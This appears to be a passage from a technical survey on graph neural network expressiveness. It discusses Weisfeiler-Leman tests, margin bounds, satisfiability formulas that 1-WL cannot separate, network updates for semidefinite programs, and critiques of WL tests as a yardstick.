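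A more powerful test can also reduce the margin. Suppose a test makes such fine distinctions that no two of $N$ training graphs share a colour. Their vectors are then orthogonal, and the best possible margin is $1/\sqrt N$. So $1/\gamma^2$ equals $N$, and the guarantee never improves with more data. A new graph that shares no colour with the training graphs gets a score of zero, so the classifier has no basis for predicting its class. Plain 1-WL has the same problem after many rounds on irregular graphs. Whether extra distinctions help depends on whether graphs of the same class still have similar vectors.

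Trained networks seem to discard many of the distinctions they could make. Subramonian and colleagues measured the similarity between pairs of graphs on six benchmarks, using first their 1-WL colours and then a trained GIN. On five of the benchmarks, the GIN similarities better predicted whether two graphs belong to the same class.

### Satisfiability

Researchers have proved that 1-WL is too weak for some tasks. One is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of its literals (variables or their negations) to be true. Networks for this task work on a graph with a node for each literal and each clause. Edges join each clause to its literals and each variable to its negation.

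Peltonen and Wattenhofer start with two small formulas. The satisfiable one requires $x=z$, $x\neq y$ and $y\neq z$, and the unsatisfiable one requires $x=z$, $x\neq y$ and $y=z$. Each requirement takes two clauses with two literals, and in both formulas every literal occurs in exactly two clauses, so 1-WL cannot separate the graphs. Replacing each clause with an edge between its two literals gives a familiar pair of graphs, $K_{3,3}$ for the satisfiable formula and the triangular prism for the unsatisfiable one.

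3-WL separates these two formulas, but Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that no fixed level of the hierarchy is enough in general. Their formulas encode the problem of directing every edge of a base graph so that an even number of edges leaves each node. The numbers of edges leaving the nodes sum to the total number of edges, so this is possible only if the sum is even. On a connected graph, an even sum is also sufficient. In a twisted copy, one edge counts as leaving both of its ends, which raises the sum by one. So exactly one of the two formulas is satisfiable, and with a suitable base graph $k$-WL cannot distinguish them. Fixing the values of a few variables first, as many solvers do, doesn't help, because any such choice in one formula has a matching choice in the other.

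This does not follow from the computational hardness of satisfiability, because satisfiability is still NP-complete when restricted to planar graphs, and 4-WL identifies every planar graph.

Peltonen and Wattenhofer ran their experiments without training any networks. They took satisfiable formulas, required all literals with the same 1-WL colour to have the same value, and used a conventional solver to check whether a solution remained. If none remains, no network bounded by 1-WL can output a solution in one pass. Randomly generated formulas nearly always passed, usually after three or four rounds, and the worst family had a failure rate of 2 per cent. Of 448 formulas from the International SAT Competition, only 234 passed. The failures included formulas from cryptography and circuit design.

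A stronger test would not fix all of the 214 failures. If a formula requires only $x\neq y$, swapping $x$ and $y$ leaves it unchanged. Even a perfect isomorphism test therefore gives them the same colour, and a network that treats all numberings alike must give them the same value, which violates the formula. Such a network needs a way to break ties, such as random inputs. The experiment does not show how many of the failures come from such symmetries and how many from the weakness of 1-WL.

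### Semidefinite programs

A semidefinite program is the problem of finding a symmetric matrix $X$ with no negative eigenvalues that minimises $\sum_{ij}C_{ij}X_{ij}$, where the matrix $C$ is given and the entries of $X$ must satisfy some linear equations. Semidefinite programs give good approximations for hard problems such as max-cut, where the goal is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

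Qian and Morris (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs to Solve Linear SDPs*, asked what a network needs to predict the best $X$. They compared three kinds of update for the entry at $(i,j)$. A plain message-passing network uses only the equations that contain the entry. A second network also collects the entries in the same row and the same column as two separate multisets, like the machine-learning 2-WL. A third uses the entries at $(i,w)$ and $(w,j)$ as a pair for each $w$, like 2-FWL.

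The first two updates provably fail on some programs because they give the same colour to two entries that have different values in the solution. The joint update never does this. The proof follows a standard solver step by step and shows that the colours determine every number the solver computes. The joint update matters because the solver has to find eigenvalues, which involves multiplying matrices.

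For each problem they generated 10,000 programs and kept a tenth of them for testing. The results for max-cut on graphs with 100 nodes are as follows, where the last two columns give the error in the minimised quantity after correcting the prediction to have no negative eigenvalues:

| Update | Loss, random graphs | Loss, 10-regular graphs | Error, random graphs | Error, 10-regular graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
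| message passing | 0.216 | 0.221 | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| separate multisets | 0.119 | 0.221 | 13.7% | 24.7% |
| joint entries | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.11% | 0.09% |

On the regular graphs, the second network cannot distinguish the rows, so it provably can do no better than the first. After training, their losses are equal. On the random graphs, the rows almost certainly all differ, so the second network could in principle distinguish the entries, but its loss is still about 2,000 times that of the third. The joint update probably helps here because it resembles the calculation the task requires.

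A conventional solver can also run faster when it starts from a good prediction. Qian and Morris report that this cut running time by up to 81 per cent on 13 max-cut programs from a public library, but they had trained the network on those same programs. On the generated max-cut programs, it cut running time by between 27 and 38 per cent.

The joint update they chose ignores which of the two entries comes first, so it is slightly weaker than it could be. They argue that unnecessary distinctions could lead to overfitting, which matches the argument about margins, but they ran no experiment that isolates this effect.

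### Are WL tests the wrong yardstick?

Subramonian and colleagues surveyed 18 people who work on graph learning and found that they disagree about what "expressive power" means. Thirteen defined it as the ability to separate non-isomorphic graphs. But when asked more specifically, ten said it also involves giving similar graphs similar representations, which no WL test guarantees. On average, respondents rated its relevance to real tasks 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 6. The sample is small, but the disagreement is a problem for a field that ranks networks by expressive power. Subramonian and colleagues propose measuring it with benchmarks designed for particular tasks.

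Cui, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *WL Tests Are Far from All We Need* that a small network may be unable to compute even one round of 1-WL. A round gives two nodes the same new colour exactly when they have collected the same colours, even if they are far apart. If the colours must stay short and no errors are allowed, information about what each node collected has to travel across the graph. They prove that the number of layers must then grow with the greatest distance between two nodes and, for messages of a fixed size, with the number of edges.

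Their other theorems make this objection much less serious in practice. If a small chance of error is acceptable, each node can compute its new colour on its own with a random hash function, and one layer is enough. For a graph with 10,000 nodes and a failure rate of one per cent, their formula requires $1.5\times10^{10}$ possible colours, which fit into 34 bits.

Their criticism of precomputed features is harder to answer. A test that receives all resistance distances can recognise cut nodes, but it needs distances for $10^8$ ordered pairs of nodes in the same graph, whereas a classical algorithm by Tarjan finds all the cut nodes in time proportional to the 20,000 edges. Comparing only what two tests separate ignores the computation done before the first round. It also ignores the work of counting patterns, which can be harder than the network's own task if the list of patterns is unrestricted.

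Cui and colleagues also argue that a list of separated pairs is a poor substitute for knowing which functions a network can compute. But the two are closely linked for graphs of limited size and networks of unlimited width. As a class, these networks separate the same graphs as 1-WL, so by standard approximation results they can approximate any function that gives the same value to graphs 1-WL does not separate. Whether training finds the right weights remains open, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not settle this either.

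The best argument for WL tests is that they can rule out a network before anyone trains it. For example, more data or better tuning would not have helped the network with separate multisets on regular graphs. Subramonian and colleagues themselves accept the tests as a valid measure for tasks that require counting small patterns. When the tests are used this way, the comparison has to start from the task, as Qian and Morris did when they looked for the weakest update that still determines the solution.
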